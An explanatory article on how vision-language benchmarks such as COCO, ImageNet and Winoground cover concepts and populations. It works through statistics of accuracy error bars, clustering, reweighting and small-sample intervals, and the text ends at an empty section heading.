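# How well vision-language evaluation datasets represent concepts, scenes and cultures

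## What it means for a test set to represent a domain

A vision-language model processes images and text together. Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) distinguish two main designs in *MultiInpaintCOCO*. A dual encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns an image and a text into separate lists of numbers, and the similarity of the lists measures how well the image and text match. A decoder model, such as Google's Gemma 3, takes an image and a written prompt and generates a written answer. People use these models to search photo collections, caption pictures and tell blind people what is in front of their camera.

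Researchers compare vision-language models on evaluation sets, also called benchmarks or test sets. An evaluation set is a fixed collection of items, and an item is one scored unit, such as an image with a question and its accepted answer. Whether the resulting percentage shows what a model understands in general, as readers often assume, depends on which images and questions are in the set.

### From an image and a text to a score

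Each item in *MultiInpaintCOCO* is a matching task with two versions of one photograph and two captions. In one item, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in one version and a giraffe in the other, because an image generator has repainted only the animal. The captions differ only in the animal's name. The model has to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, and the item counts as correct only if all four choices are right. A dual encoder that assigned similarities at random would get one item in six right, because both true image-caption pairs outscore both false pairs in 4 of the 24 possible orders. Qwen 3 VL 8B, a decoder model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 72.3% of the 953 English items right.

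*Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) illustrates question answering with a picture of a cat staring out of a window at some birds. The question is "How many birds are there?" and only the exact string "four" is scored as correct. Exact matching can be harsh, since a model that answers "bird" when the accepted answer is "eagle" scores no better than one that answers "table". Some datasets therefore collect answers from several people and give credit for agreeing with them.

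Both kinds of item count toward benchmark accuracy, the share of items in an evaluation set that a model gets right. The 72.3% is the accuracy on 953 items. Inferring anything wider from it requires an assumption about how those items relate to everything else the model might face.

### Coverage, balance and representativeness

Six terms help to state that premise. The *target population* is the full range of images, questions and users that someone wants a score to apply to. A *concept* is a kind of object, attribute, relation, action, scene or practice that an item tests. *Concept coverage* is which concepts in the claimed domain appear in the set, and how many items test each one. *Balance* is how evenly the items are spread across chosen groups, such as scene types or countries. *Representativeness* is how closely the make-up of the set matches the target population. The *sampling frame*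 is the list or source that the items come from.

"Representative" has long had several meanings. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) found that it can mean typical, proportionate to the population, or something like inclusive. The proportionate sense is the most exact. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses this sense, defining a representative sample as one that contains the key characteristics in similar proportions to the population.

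A test set can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a developer is building an app that answers blind people's questions about photographs they take in kitchens and on streets. Usage records show that 80% of the photographs show kitchens. The developer lists 20 concepts, ten for kitchens and ten for streets. One of the kitchen concepts is the charcoal stove, which appears in one photograph in 200. The test set has 100 photographs, each with one question about one concept. The developer then replaces some of the photographs with others.

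| Make-up of the 100 photographs | Concept coverage | Balance between scenes | Match with the users' 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kitchens and 50 streets, five photographs per concept | 20 of 20 | Even | No |
| The same, with gas hobs in place of the charcoal stoves | 19 of 20 | Even | No |
| 80 kitchens and 20 streets, at least two photographs per concept | 20 of 20 | Uneven | Yes |
| 80 kitchens and 20 streets, no charcoal stoves | 19 of 20 | Uneven | Yes |

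Each property holds somewhere in the table while each of the other two fails.

The properties also differ in what it takes to check them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, suggest entropy as one measure of variety. Entropy is the sum of each group's share multiplied by the logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. The 50:50 set scores 0.69, the maximum for two groups, and the 80:20 set scores 0.50. Anyone can compute this from the set alone, but measuring representativeness also requires the population's distribution. As the white paper points out, if nobody knows that distribution, nobody can show that a sample matches it. The imaginary developer has usage records to compare with, but makers of general-purpose evaluation sets rarely have similar data.

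A test set is also known to match its domain only on the characteristics someone has checked. The 80:20 set could still consist entirely of daylight photographs. Chasalow and Levy call a match on every variable the "universal representativeness ideal" and note that it is impossible.

Even then, a test set can be unrepresentative if its sampling frame is wrong, and the problem is easy to miss. Suppose the developer keeps the 80:20 split but takes the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr instead of from the app's users. Sighted photographers mostly keep the kettle in the picture. The blurred, half-cropped kettle that a blind user might send has almost no chance of entering the set, and adding another 10,000 Flickr pictures would hardly improve its chances.

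### Why representativeness and balance conflict

In a set of *n* items that mirrors the population, the expected number of items for a concept with share *p* is about *n* × *p*. For the charcoal stove, that is 100 × 1/200, or half an item, and a random draw of 100 photographs will contain none about 61% of the time. The developer would need 4,000 photographs to expect 20 charcoal stoves. The evenly spread set includes five, but that makes charcoal stoves 5% of the test when they are 0.5% of what users photograph. A set cannot both mirror the population and spread its items evenly unless the population is itself even across the chosen groups.

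The choice of set changes the overall score. A model that is right on 90% of kitchen items and 60% of street items scores 84% on the 80:20 set and 75% on the 50:50 set. The 84% estimates how often the app's users will get a correct answer. The 75% does not estimate this, but the 50:50 set has 50 street items instead of 20, so it measures accuracy on street items with less sampling error (the chance variation from testing only some of the possible photographs). A representative set therefore suits claims about expected performance in a stated use, while a balanced set suits comparisons between groups, including the claim that a model has no weak group among those chosen. Claims of breadth, such as "this model recognises kitchen equipment", depend first on coverage, since a set without charcoal stoves provides no direct evidence about them.

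Weighting can partly correct a test set whose proportions differ from those of the domain. Chasalow and Levy describe how Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work helped establish sampling designs in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. The unequal chances do no harm as long as they are known and used to weight the results afterwards. The developer can similarly recover the 84% from the 50:50 set by weighting the kitchen result by 0.8 and the street result by 0.2. But this method requires the population shares or the selection chances, and neither is known for pictures from a keyword search. Weighting also cannot make up for a concept that has no items in the test set.

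Real datasets show the same tension. SUN, which was collected by searching for types of scene, contains 20,213 labelled walls but only 349 boats and 179 airplanes. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted many examples of every category in *Microsoft COCO*, so they removed candidate categories for which more than 5,000 examples were hard to find. This made the dataset more even, but partly by leaving out rarer things, which reduced its coverage.

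Test sets cannot always be balanced. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, which worked for only one attribute at a time because some groups defined by both race and gender had too few pictures. Kafle and colleagues judge it infeasible to rebalance every type of question in a large set of natural images, and possibly counterproductive, because the natural frequencies carry information. But they also object to leaving the set as it is, because when easy skills such as spotting a large object are averaged with hard ones such as counting, the average can look good while performance on the hard skills stays poor. They would divide the items by skill, though they concede that nobody has clearly defined the best way to do it.

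Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured a related trade-off with census data. They trained models on samples of equal size to predict Californians' incomes. A sample that mirrored the population by age, sex and race gave almost the same error as the full data (0.7915 against 0.7912). A sample that deliberately favoured unusual people gave a larger error (0.8321), but the disparity between predictions for White and Native American people fell from 0.240 to 0.164. Because these samples were used for training, the results apply to test sets only by analogy.

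Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets in a track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference. They found that 61% appealed to the variety of their data and 14% to its likeness to a population, though a paper could do both. In a smaller group of computer-vision papers, the figures were 84% and 31%. If those papers are any guide, most datasets are better suited to questions about breadth than to questions about how often a model will be right in use.

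### Where the images and the text come from

A large part of vision-language evaluation relies on a few annotation sources, meaning the images, label lists, instructions and people that supply a test set's content.

- **COCO** consists of 328,000 photographs from Flickr. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, labelled the objects, and Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, had workers there write the captions, normally five to a picture.
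- **Flickr30k** also holds Flickr photographs, of everyday activities and events according to *From Show to Tell* (2021), and Mechanical Turk workers wrote its captions too.
- **Visual Genome** reuses 108,249 images that appear both in COCO and in a collection of 100 million images known as YFCC100M; crowd workers wrote an average of 42 short descriptions and 17 question-answer pairs for each, as Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Genome*, report.
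- **ImageNet** has about 14 million images from web searches, and its text is a list of category names from WordNet, an English lexical database that linguists had built for other purposes.
- **Web alt-text** is the description that the author of a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it, so the images are whatever the crawled pages contain. Text from the web matters mostly for training: CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs found there, according to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025).

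COCO, Flickr30k and Visual Genome thus share a sampling frame, and all of Visual Genome's pictures are COCO pictures. Good results on all three are therefore weaker evidence of generality than good results on three separately sourced datasets would be. The sources are also old, but still in use. *PaMuk-Bench* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, 2026) started from 10,200 English prompts, 10,000 of them COCO captions. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) includes COCO captioning in its tests. The elephant and the giraffe also come from a COCO photograph and its edited copy.

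### How the concern arose

In 2016, Krishna and colleagues presented Visual Genome as a general-purpose representation of the visual world, "without bias toward a particular task". Torralba and Efros had argued in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that it makes little sense to call a representation bias-free without naming an observer and a task. They began with a game in which players guessed which of twelve well-known object-recognition datasets a picture came from. Most people in their laboratories got more than 75% right, and a simple classifier got 39%, where chance was 8%. Given only cropped cars from five datasets, the classifier still named the source 61% of the time, where chance was 20%. One dataset favoured side views of cars, and another favoured racing cars.

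Torralba and Efros then trained recognisers on one dataset and tested them on others. For finding images that contain cars, average precision (a measure of how well a system ranks pictures with a car above pictures without) fell from 53.4% on the dataset used for training to 27.5% on the others. Differences in difficulty between the test sets explain some of that gap. Person recognisers trained on ImageNet, for example, did better on the other datasets than on ImageNet, because two of them were easy. The methods of 2011 were also weak by later standards, and Torralba and Efros acknowledged that the algorithms might be partly responsible. Their more durable point is that establishing a dataset's bias would require comparing it with the visual world, which would itself have to be represented by another dataset.

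In *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015), Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues asked that new datasets include measurements that could indicate bias. They proposed vocabulary size, sentence complexity, the ratio of abstract to concrete words, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on one dataset predicts the sentences in another. Nearly all of these describe the text. For the images, they proposed little beyond the variety of subjects and scenes and the richness of the labels, and they only roughly estimated reporting bias, the gap between what people mention and what is there.

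In the position paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) shifted the criticism from datasets to the claims people base on them. The title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything, and finds a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. They saw ImageNet's categories, which run from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", as a similar collection, a convenient list that the field had come to treat as covering visual ability. Using case studies, they argued that unbounded claims to "visual understanding" lack construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure what its users say it measures, and that adding more categories would not help. They still saw a use for benchmarks on concrete, well-scoped tasks, where one can at least say which images and questions belong to the population.

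## What statistics allows a small or skewed sample to show

An evaluation set contains only some of the images and questions in its target population, even when test-makers can define that population exactly. Its score can therefore differ from the score on the whole population for two reasons. *Chance error*, or sampling error, comes from which items happen to be included, and it shrinks as the set grows. *Selection error* occurs when a source supplies some kinds of item more readily than others, and adding items from the same source does not reduce it.

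The error bars on benchmark scores normally cover only chance error. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) likewise warned criminologists that the standard error measures how much results vary from sample to sample and leaves out bias.

### Accuracy on these items and accuracy on others like them

An error bar also depends on which quantity is being estimated. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) gives the example of a machine that makes bolts, which come in boxes of 100. The owner may want to know how many bolts in one box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. Checking every bolt in the box answers the first question exactly but gives only an estimate for the second.

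In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3), which draws the same distinction for AI benchmarks. It contrasts benchmark accuracy with *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. Statisticians call this wider collection of items a superpopulation.

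Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows where the two part company. Miller splits the score on item *i* into *xᵢ*, the average the model would get if someone put the item to it many times, and a random part with variance *σᵢ*², the luck of one particular answer. For *n* independently drawn items, the variance of the average score is

(Var(*x*) + average *σᵢ*²) / *n*.

Var(*x*) reflects how much the items differ in difficulty for the model, and it matters only when generalizing to other items. The variation between answers to the same item, *σᵢ*², matters whether or not one generalizes, and evaluators can reduce its effect by asking each question repeatedly. In one of Miller's illustrations, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, so Var(*x*) is 1/12 and the average *σᵢ*² is 1/6. For a set of 400 such items, the 95% intervals are as follows.

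| Answers per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.0 points | ±4.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.3 points | ±3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.8 points |

A dual encoder such as CLIP computes the same similarities every time, so its accuracy on a benchmark has no chance error. If it gets 200 of 400 items right, its accuracy on those 400 is exactly 50%, and any uncertainty is about its accuracy on other items.

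Confusing accuracy on a fixed set of problems with accuracy on new ones produces error bars that are wrong for both. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a study of code-writing tests by Zhou and colleagues in which the interval came from pooling repeated answers. That interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. The choice of target can also affect model comparisons, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes in *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3.

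Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple model of this type is

log(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)) = *a* − *dᵢ*, with *dᵢ* ~ Normal(0, *τ*²),

where *pᵢ* is the chance that the AI model answers item *i* correctly, *a* is its ability and *dᵢ* is the item's difficulty. Fitting this to the answers of many AI models gives an estimate of each one's ability and of *τ*, the spread of difficulty. Generalized accuracy is then the average of *p* over the whole bell curve of difficulties, including difficulties that no item in the set happens to have.

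Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three text benchmarks. It gave estimates similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions, such as the bell curve above, although NIST points out that evaluators have some ways to check them.

The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. On the task about small tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but their results varied more from question to question. The pattern was reversed on the other task, which asks whether logical arguments are valid. For the tables task, an evaluator would therefore gain more from writing new questions than from repeating old ones.

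But the mixed model estimates the distribution of item difficulty from the items in the set. If the set includes no charcoal stoves, the superpopulation covers them only under the assumption that they are no harder or easier than the items the set does include. Generalized accuracy still depends on the items being a sample from the domain of interest.

### The standard error and the cost of similar items

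When each item is simply right or wrong and the items are independent draws, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* items is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. With 400 items and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.5 points and the interval is about ±5 points, so the generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 55%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

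Independence is often false for vision-language sets. Several questions may concern one photograph, and Visual Genome has an average of 17 per image. Ten items may test the same concept, and a model that fails to recognise a charcoal stove in one picture will probably fail in the next. For such clusters Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*).

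Here *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If the model tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

The formula is simpler when all clusters are the same size. Suppose *n* items are grouped into clusters of *m*, each score has variance *v*, and scores in the same cluster have correlation *ρ*. There are *n*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster, and each adds *ρv* to the variance of the total score, so the variance of the average is (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). The second factor is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size.

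If the 400 items cover 40 concepts with ten items each, and the correlation within a concept is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 400 items then carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the confidence interval widens from about ±5 points to about ±9.

Collecting more pictures of the same concepts barely narrows the interval. With 100 items for each of the 40 concepts, 4,000 in all, it is still about ±8.6 points. Spreading the original 400 items over 200 concepts, two per concept, narrows it to about ±5.6 points. Concept coverage therefore affects a score's precision as well as its breadth.

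These wide intervals apply to anyone using the 40 concepts as a sample of a larger domain. For a developer whose app has to recognise only those 40, the choice of concepts adds no uncertainty. With ten independently drawn pictures of each concept, that developer's interval would be about ±4 points, slightly narrower than the simple formula gives.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, though similar values occur. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on three text benchmarks, with and without accounting for clustering. MGSM has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for clustering multiplied its standard error by 1.88, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the multiplier was 3.05, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030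 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the multiplier was 1.10. Because the effect varies this much, an evaluator has to estimate it for each set.

Estimating a standard error for clustered images requires knowing what the clusters are, and images can share a photographer, a city or some other trait that nobody recorded. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers deciding whether to cite people for violations, where each decision depended on a randomly chosen case among the previous four. The correlation between neighbouring cases was about 0.12, which an analyst of 100 cases would be unlikely to notice. But the correct standard error was 6.2 points, while the usual formula gave 3.8.

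### Why more items do not cure a skewed source

Suppose 90% of the items in an evaluation set come from region A, where a model is right 85% of the time, and 10% come from region B, where it is right 60% of the time. Its expected score is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 = 82.5%. If 40% of the model's users live in region A and 60% in region B, its expected accuracy for them is 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70%.

The selection error of 12.5 points is the excess share of region A (0.5) multiplied by the difference in accuracy (25 points). With more than two groups, it is the sum over groups of (share in the set − share in the population) × accuracy. A skewed set therefore doesn't distort the overall score if the model is equally accurate on every group, but it can greatly inflate the score if the over-represented groups are easier.

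That calculation does not depend on the number of items. The 95% interval around 82.5% is about ±2.3 points with 1,000 items and about ±0.2 points with 100,000. The larger set is more misleading because its narrower interval excludes the correct answer more firmly.

ImageNet has roughly 100 evaluation images for each of 1,000 classes, enough to keep chance error in the overall score to a fraction of a point. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by imitating the original collection procedure, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images had been collected, rather than to years of tuning models to the old test set, because newer models dropped less.

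The grader can also introduce an error that more items will not remove. Some tests ask for free-form answers and use a language model as judge, and a judge that gives higher scores to one system's style will do so on every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives this part of the error as *σ*²(system × judge) divided by the number of judges. In a study of text benchmarks with nine judges, Anand estimated that with a single judge and unlimited items, two systems would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0–5 scale for the difference to be detectable. When judges instead picked the better of two answers, this error nearly disappeared, but the answer shown first gained an advantage.

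### What reweighting costs

If the evaluator knows the users' regional shares, weighting can recover the 70% from the skewed set, just as it recovered the 84% for kitchens and streets. For groups with accuracy *a* and population share *π*, the variance of the reweighted score is

Σ *π*² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *n*(group).

With 900 items from region A and 100 from region B, reweighting moves the estimate to 70% and widens the 95% interval from about ±2.3 to about ±5.8 points. Region B's 100 items now account for 60% of the score and 97% of its variance. The reweighted set is about as informative as 220 items drawn in the right proportions.

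The same formula should determine which items to collect next. Another 500 items from region A would leave the interval at ±5.8 points, while another 500 from region B would cut it to about ±2.5.

However, reweighting corrects only for differences between the groups. If the 100 pictures from region B all show hotel lobbies, the 60% figure may be wrong for the region, and giving it more weight would then increase the error in the overall estimate.

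### What a handful of items can establish

The average score over a whole set can be fairly precise even when the scores for single concepts are nearly worthless. Suppose a model answers all ten charcoal-stove items correctly. If its true error rate were *e*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *e*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *e* reaches about 26%. The model could therefore still fail on a quarter of charcoal stoves. Ruling out an error rate above 5% by the same standard takes 59 correct answers without a mistake. If a set has no items for a concept, it can't be used to estimate the error rate for that concept.

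Breaking down a score by concept can also show strengths and weaknesses that the model doesn't have. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of 40 concepts and is tested with ten independent items per concept, then on average about 14 concepts will show a perfect score and about three will show 70% or less. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model is better at bicycles than umbrellas.

Comparing regions takes more items than most people would guess. To detect a difference *δ* between accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each region needs about

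*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *δ*²

items. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, at 80%. For 80% against 75%, the answer is about 1,090 items in each region. With only 100 in each, the test would detect the gap about one time in eight. If the items were clustered as in the earlier example, with a design effect of 3.7, each region would need about 4,000. A non-significant difference between two small regional samples is therefore poor evidence that a model works equally well in both.

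Comparing two models is easier, because both can be tested on the same items, so differences in item difficulty partly cancel out. In an example where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and their answers don't vary randomly, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items. Scores for two regions usually can't be paired this way, because the regions have different photographs.

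All these intervals except the one for ten correct answers assume that the average score follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees only as the number of items grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against relying on the theorem below a few hundred items. When a model gets every item right, even if there are only ten, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the formula gives 100% accuracy with no uncertainty.

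They tested the methods on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. With ten items, at most 82% of the intervals can contain it, because all eleven possible scores from zero to ten are equally likely in this set-up and the two extreme scores give intervals of zero width. Clustered standard errors also failed on small sets.

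Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. For ten correct answers out of ten, both put the lower limit at about 72%. For small clustered sets, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked properly in their simulations. The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian method because they drew accuracies from the same even distribution it assumes. When they changed the distribution, the Bayesian method generally still did no worse than the bell-curve method.

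Critics of the bell curve accept that it works well with thousands of items, and a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 items is modest. The criticism matters most for scores on single concepts or countries, which may be based on a few dozen items even in a large dataset.

Recht, whose group rebuilt the ImageNet test, thinks such refinements miss the point. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) argues that with a 15-question mathematics contest one should simply look at the answers, because a machine that solves even one problem is interesting. That is fair when the claim is that a model can do something at all and lucky guesses are rare. Contest answers are hard to guess, but a dual encoder that assigned similarities at random would solve one *MultiInpaintCOCO* item in six. A single success also cannot show how often the model will succeed, so it cannot support a claim about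 accuracy in a region or on a concept.

### Whether the items are a sample of anything

A more basic objection applies to sets of any size. COCO's photographs are not a random sample of the visual world, and Miller's analysis assumes that questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" superpopulation. Berk and Freedman criticised this kind of assumption more than two decades earlier. They wrote that researchers with convenient data often assume a population defined only as whatever the data could be a random sample of. The definition is circular, and "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) applies a similar standard to comparisons of AI agents, holding that the results describe only the entries tested unless there is a sampling frame or good grounds for treating observed and future entries as interchangeable.

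Berk and Freedman accept that a researcher can treat the data in hand as the whole population, provided that the conclusions are limited to those data. Ye considers this the right target for comparing two models on the same published benchmark or auditing a fixed bank of items. A claim such as "Model X is right on 72% of these items" requires no imaginary population, but it doesn't cover other photographs.

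Another option is to draw the sample at random from an actual population. Evaluators sometimes do this to save money, by testing a model on a random subset of a large benchmark, where the full benchmark is the population. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) gives the exact factor by which to multiply the spread of the scores in this case, which is √((*N* − *k*) / (*k*(*N* − 1))) for *k* items out of *N*. For 400 items out of 1,000 at 50% accuracy, the interval is about ±3.8 points, and it shrinks to zero when *k* equals *N*. The same procedure would work for an app's own photographs if the developer had a complete list of them to draw from.

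In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) propose replacing the unseen distribution with a named, finite population. They focus on predictions about people and show that the choice of population can change those predictions. When they trained models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, about 10% of the predictions changed by at least 10% depending on whether the training data covered one year or four.

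They also prove that most of learning theory still holds. If enough items are drawn from a finite set, the error on those items is close to the error on the whole set for the vast majority of possible draws. The proof counts draws and uses no probabilities. But applying the result to a particular evaluation set requires assuming that the set is one of these typical draws, and a set made of whatever was on Flickr may not be. Naming the population makes the claim precise enough to dispute, but it doesn't make the set a random draw.

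A sample might also represent a population without being random. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends the old practice of deliberately choosing a sample that matches the population on all relevant features. For an evaluation set, the relevant features are those that affect whether the model is right. This requires less than matching on every variable, but someone has to argue that the list of features is complete, and new models may make errors because of features that did not affect old ones.

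Error bars are useful even when the sampling is doubtful. They show how much a score could have varied by chance if the items had been drawn at random, though clustering and selection usually make the real uncertainty larger. If a two-point lead falls within even this optimistic interval, it cannot support a general claim that one model is better. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) objected that such intervals create a façade of rigour, because over-generalization is a systematic error and usually larger than the random error they measure. Another participant asked what else would make researchers' claims match their evidence.

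Freiesleben and Zezulka propose using validity theory from educational testing, which requires people to state the inference they want to draw from a score and defend each step. They divide the reasoning from a benchmark score to a claim about general ability into three inferences.

- **Generalization** goes from the score to expected performance on items from the same source. It holds if the models are independent of the test items, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.
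- **Extrapolation** goes to other relevant benchmarks. It holds if performance is stable across related problems and sources of data, and if scores on one metric are informative about scores on others.
- **Conceptualization** goes to the task itself, such as recognising what is in a picture. It holds if the test captures the essentials of the task, the data adequately represent the relevant classes, and the metric reflects success.

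Standard errors help only with generalization, and they assume independent draws from one distribution, which can't be tested directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka find good evidence that model rankings on ImageNet carry over to other image-classification datasets, and equally good evidence that the scores do not. They therefore recommend claims about which model is better over claims about how accurate any model is.

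They also have reservations about conceptualization. The ImageNet challenge gives each picture one label, although about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. If a photograph of a dog on a street is labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets no credit when its five guesses are two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. Collecting more street scenes under the same rules would repeat the problem.

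## Re-analyses of small diagnostic tests

Some researchers build diagnostic tests for a single ability instead of a whole domain. They write a few hundred items by hand, designed so that a model without the ability should fail. Because the tests are small, other researchers can read every item and check which abilities it actually requires.

### Winoground and its first conclusion

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests composition, the ability to work out what a sentence means from how its words are arranged. Four experts in vision-and-language research wrote 400 pairs of captions and chose two photographs from Getty Images for each pair. The captions in a pair use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", so a model that registers only which words occur cannot tell them apart.

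Each item has three scores. Suppose a model assigns these similarities:

| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a mug in grass | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Photograph of grass in a mug | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The item earns a text score if the right caption has the higher similarity for each photograph, as it does here. It earns an image score if the right photograph has the higher similarity for each caption. It doesn't here, because "some grass in a mug" is more similar to the first photograph (0.28) than to the second (0.26). The group score requires both, as in *MultiInpaintCOCO*, so the item counts as a failure. Random similarities would earn the text and image scores on 25% of items each, and the group score on 16.7%.

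Thrush and colleagues tested 19 model versions, and all had group scores below 16.7%. The best, VinVL, scored 14.5% and CLIP scored 8.0%, while crowd workers scored 85.5%. Thrush and colleagues concluded that the models fell far short of what researchers might have hoped for in this kind of reasoning.

Winoground's published confidence intervals are wide and unreliable. VinVL's runs from 6.7% to 22.4%, which includes chance. The paper computes the intervals by dividing the items into four groups of 100 and applying Student's t-distribution to the four group means, but four numbers are too few to estimate a spread reliably. People scored 85.5% and VinVL 14.5%, and the usual formula for independent items gives both scores the same interval, about ±3.5 points. The published intervals are ±11.7 points for people and ±7.9 for VinVL. For one version of an older model, VSE++, the four group scores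 can only have been 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the published interval is ±0.9 points, half of what the usual formula gives. The main result, a 71-point gap between people and the best model, still holds, but the published intervals are a poor guide to which model beat which.

### What else the items demand

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) tagged the Winoground items that required something besides composition. In 38 items, the answer depends on a detail that is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, such as a person's eye colour. They tagged 56 items for unusual images and 50 for unusual captions, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. Some items require outside knowledge, for instance that "chaud" is French for hot. Others depend on a set phrase such as "banana split" and hardly involve composition.

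Some items also have a caption that fits both photographs. People have trouble with these too, because the crowd workers saw only one photograph and one caption at a time. All ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, although the child looks through the glass in one and only holds it in the other. The human score of 85.5% is therefore probably too low.

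After the tagging, 171 items remained that tested only composition. A model could fail the other 229, or 57% of the set, for some additional reason. For example, CLIP's group score was zero on the 38 visually difficult items.

This changed what a low score on the full set means, but the models still did badly on the 171 plain items. Newer dual encoders show the same pattern. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) gives Google's SigLIP 2 a group score of 10.75% on all 400 items and 11.70% on the 171. The model got 20 of the 171 plain items right and 23 of the other 229 (10%), so the extra difficulties in those other items explain almost none of its failure.

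To locate the problem, Diwan and colleagues then had each model rank all 800 captions for every photograph. CLIP placed the right caption in its top ten 78.4% of the time, and LXMERT, an older model, did so 15.6% of the time. Their group scores were 9.5% and 2.75%. Winoground's strict scoring thus gives the two models similar scores even though CLIP is far better at the ordinary task of finding a caption.

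Diwan and colleagues also reworded the captions automatically, so that the two in a pair no longer shared all their words. In the internal representations of UNITER, another of the models, a simple boundary separated the rewordings of one caption from those of the other in 84.7% of cases, against 19.0% when the rewordings were shuffled together. The representations therefore clearly distinguished the captions, but adding the rewordings to the matching task only raised UNITER's group score from 7.25% to 8.25%. Diwan and colleagues inferred that the weak point was probably linking the text to the image. They tested three models, all in English, so the diagnosis may not hold for models built differently.

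They recommended reporting results separately for each tag, and *Long Story Short* (2025) does so for a group of dual encoders. The best model varies by tag, but with 38 items and a score of 30%, the 95% interval is about ±15 points, so much of that variation could be chance.

### Newer models and a change of scoring

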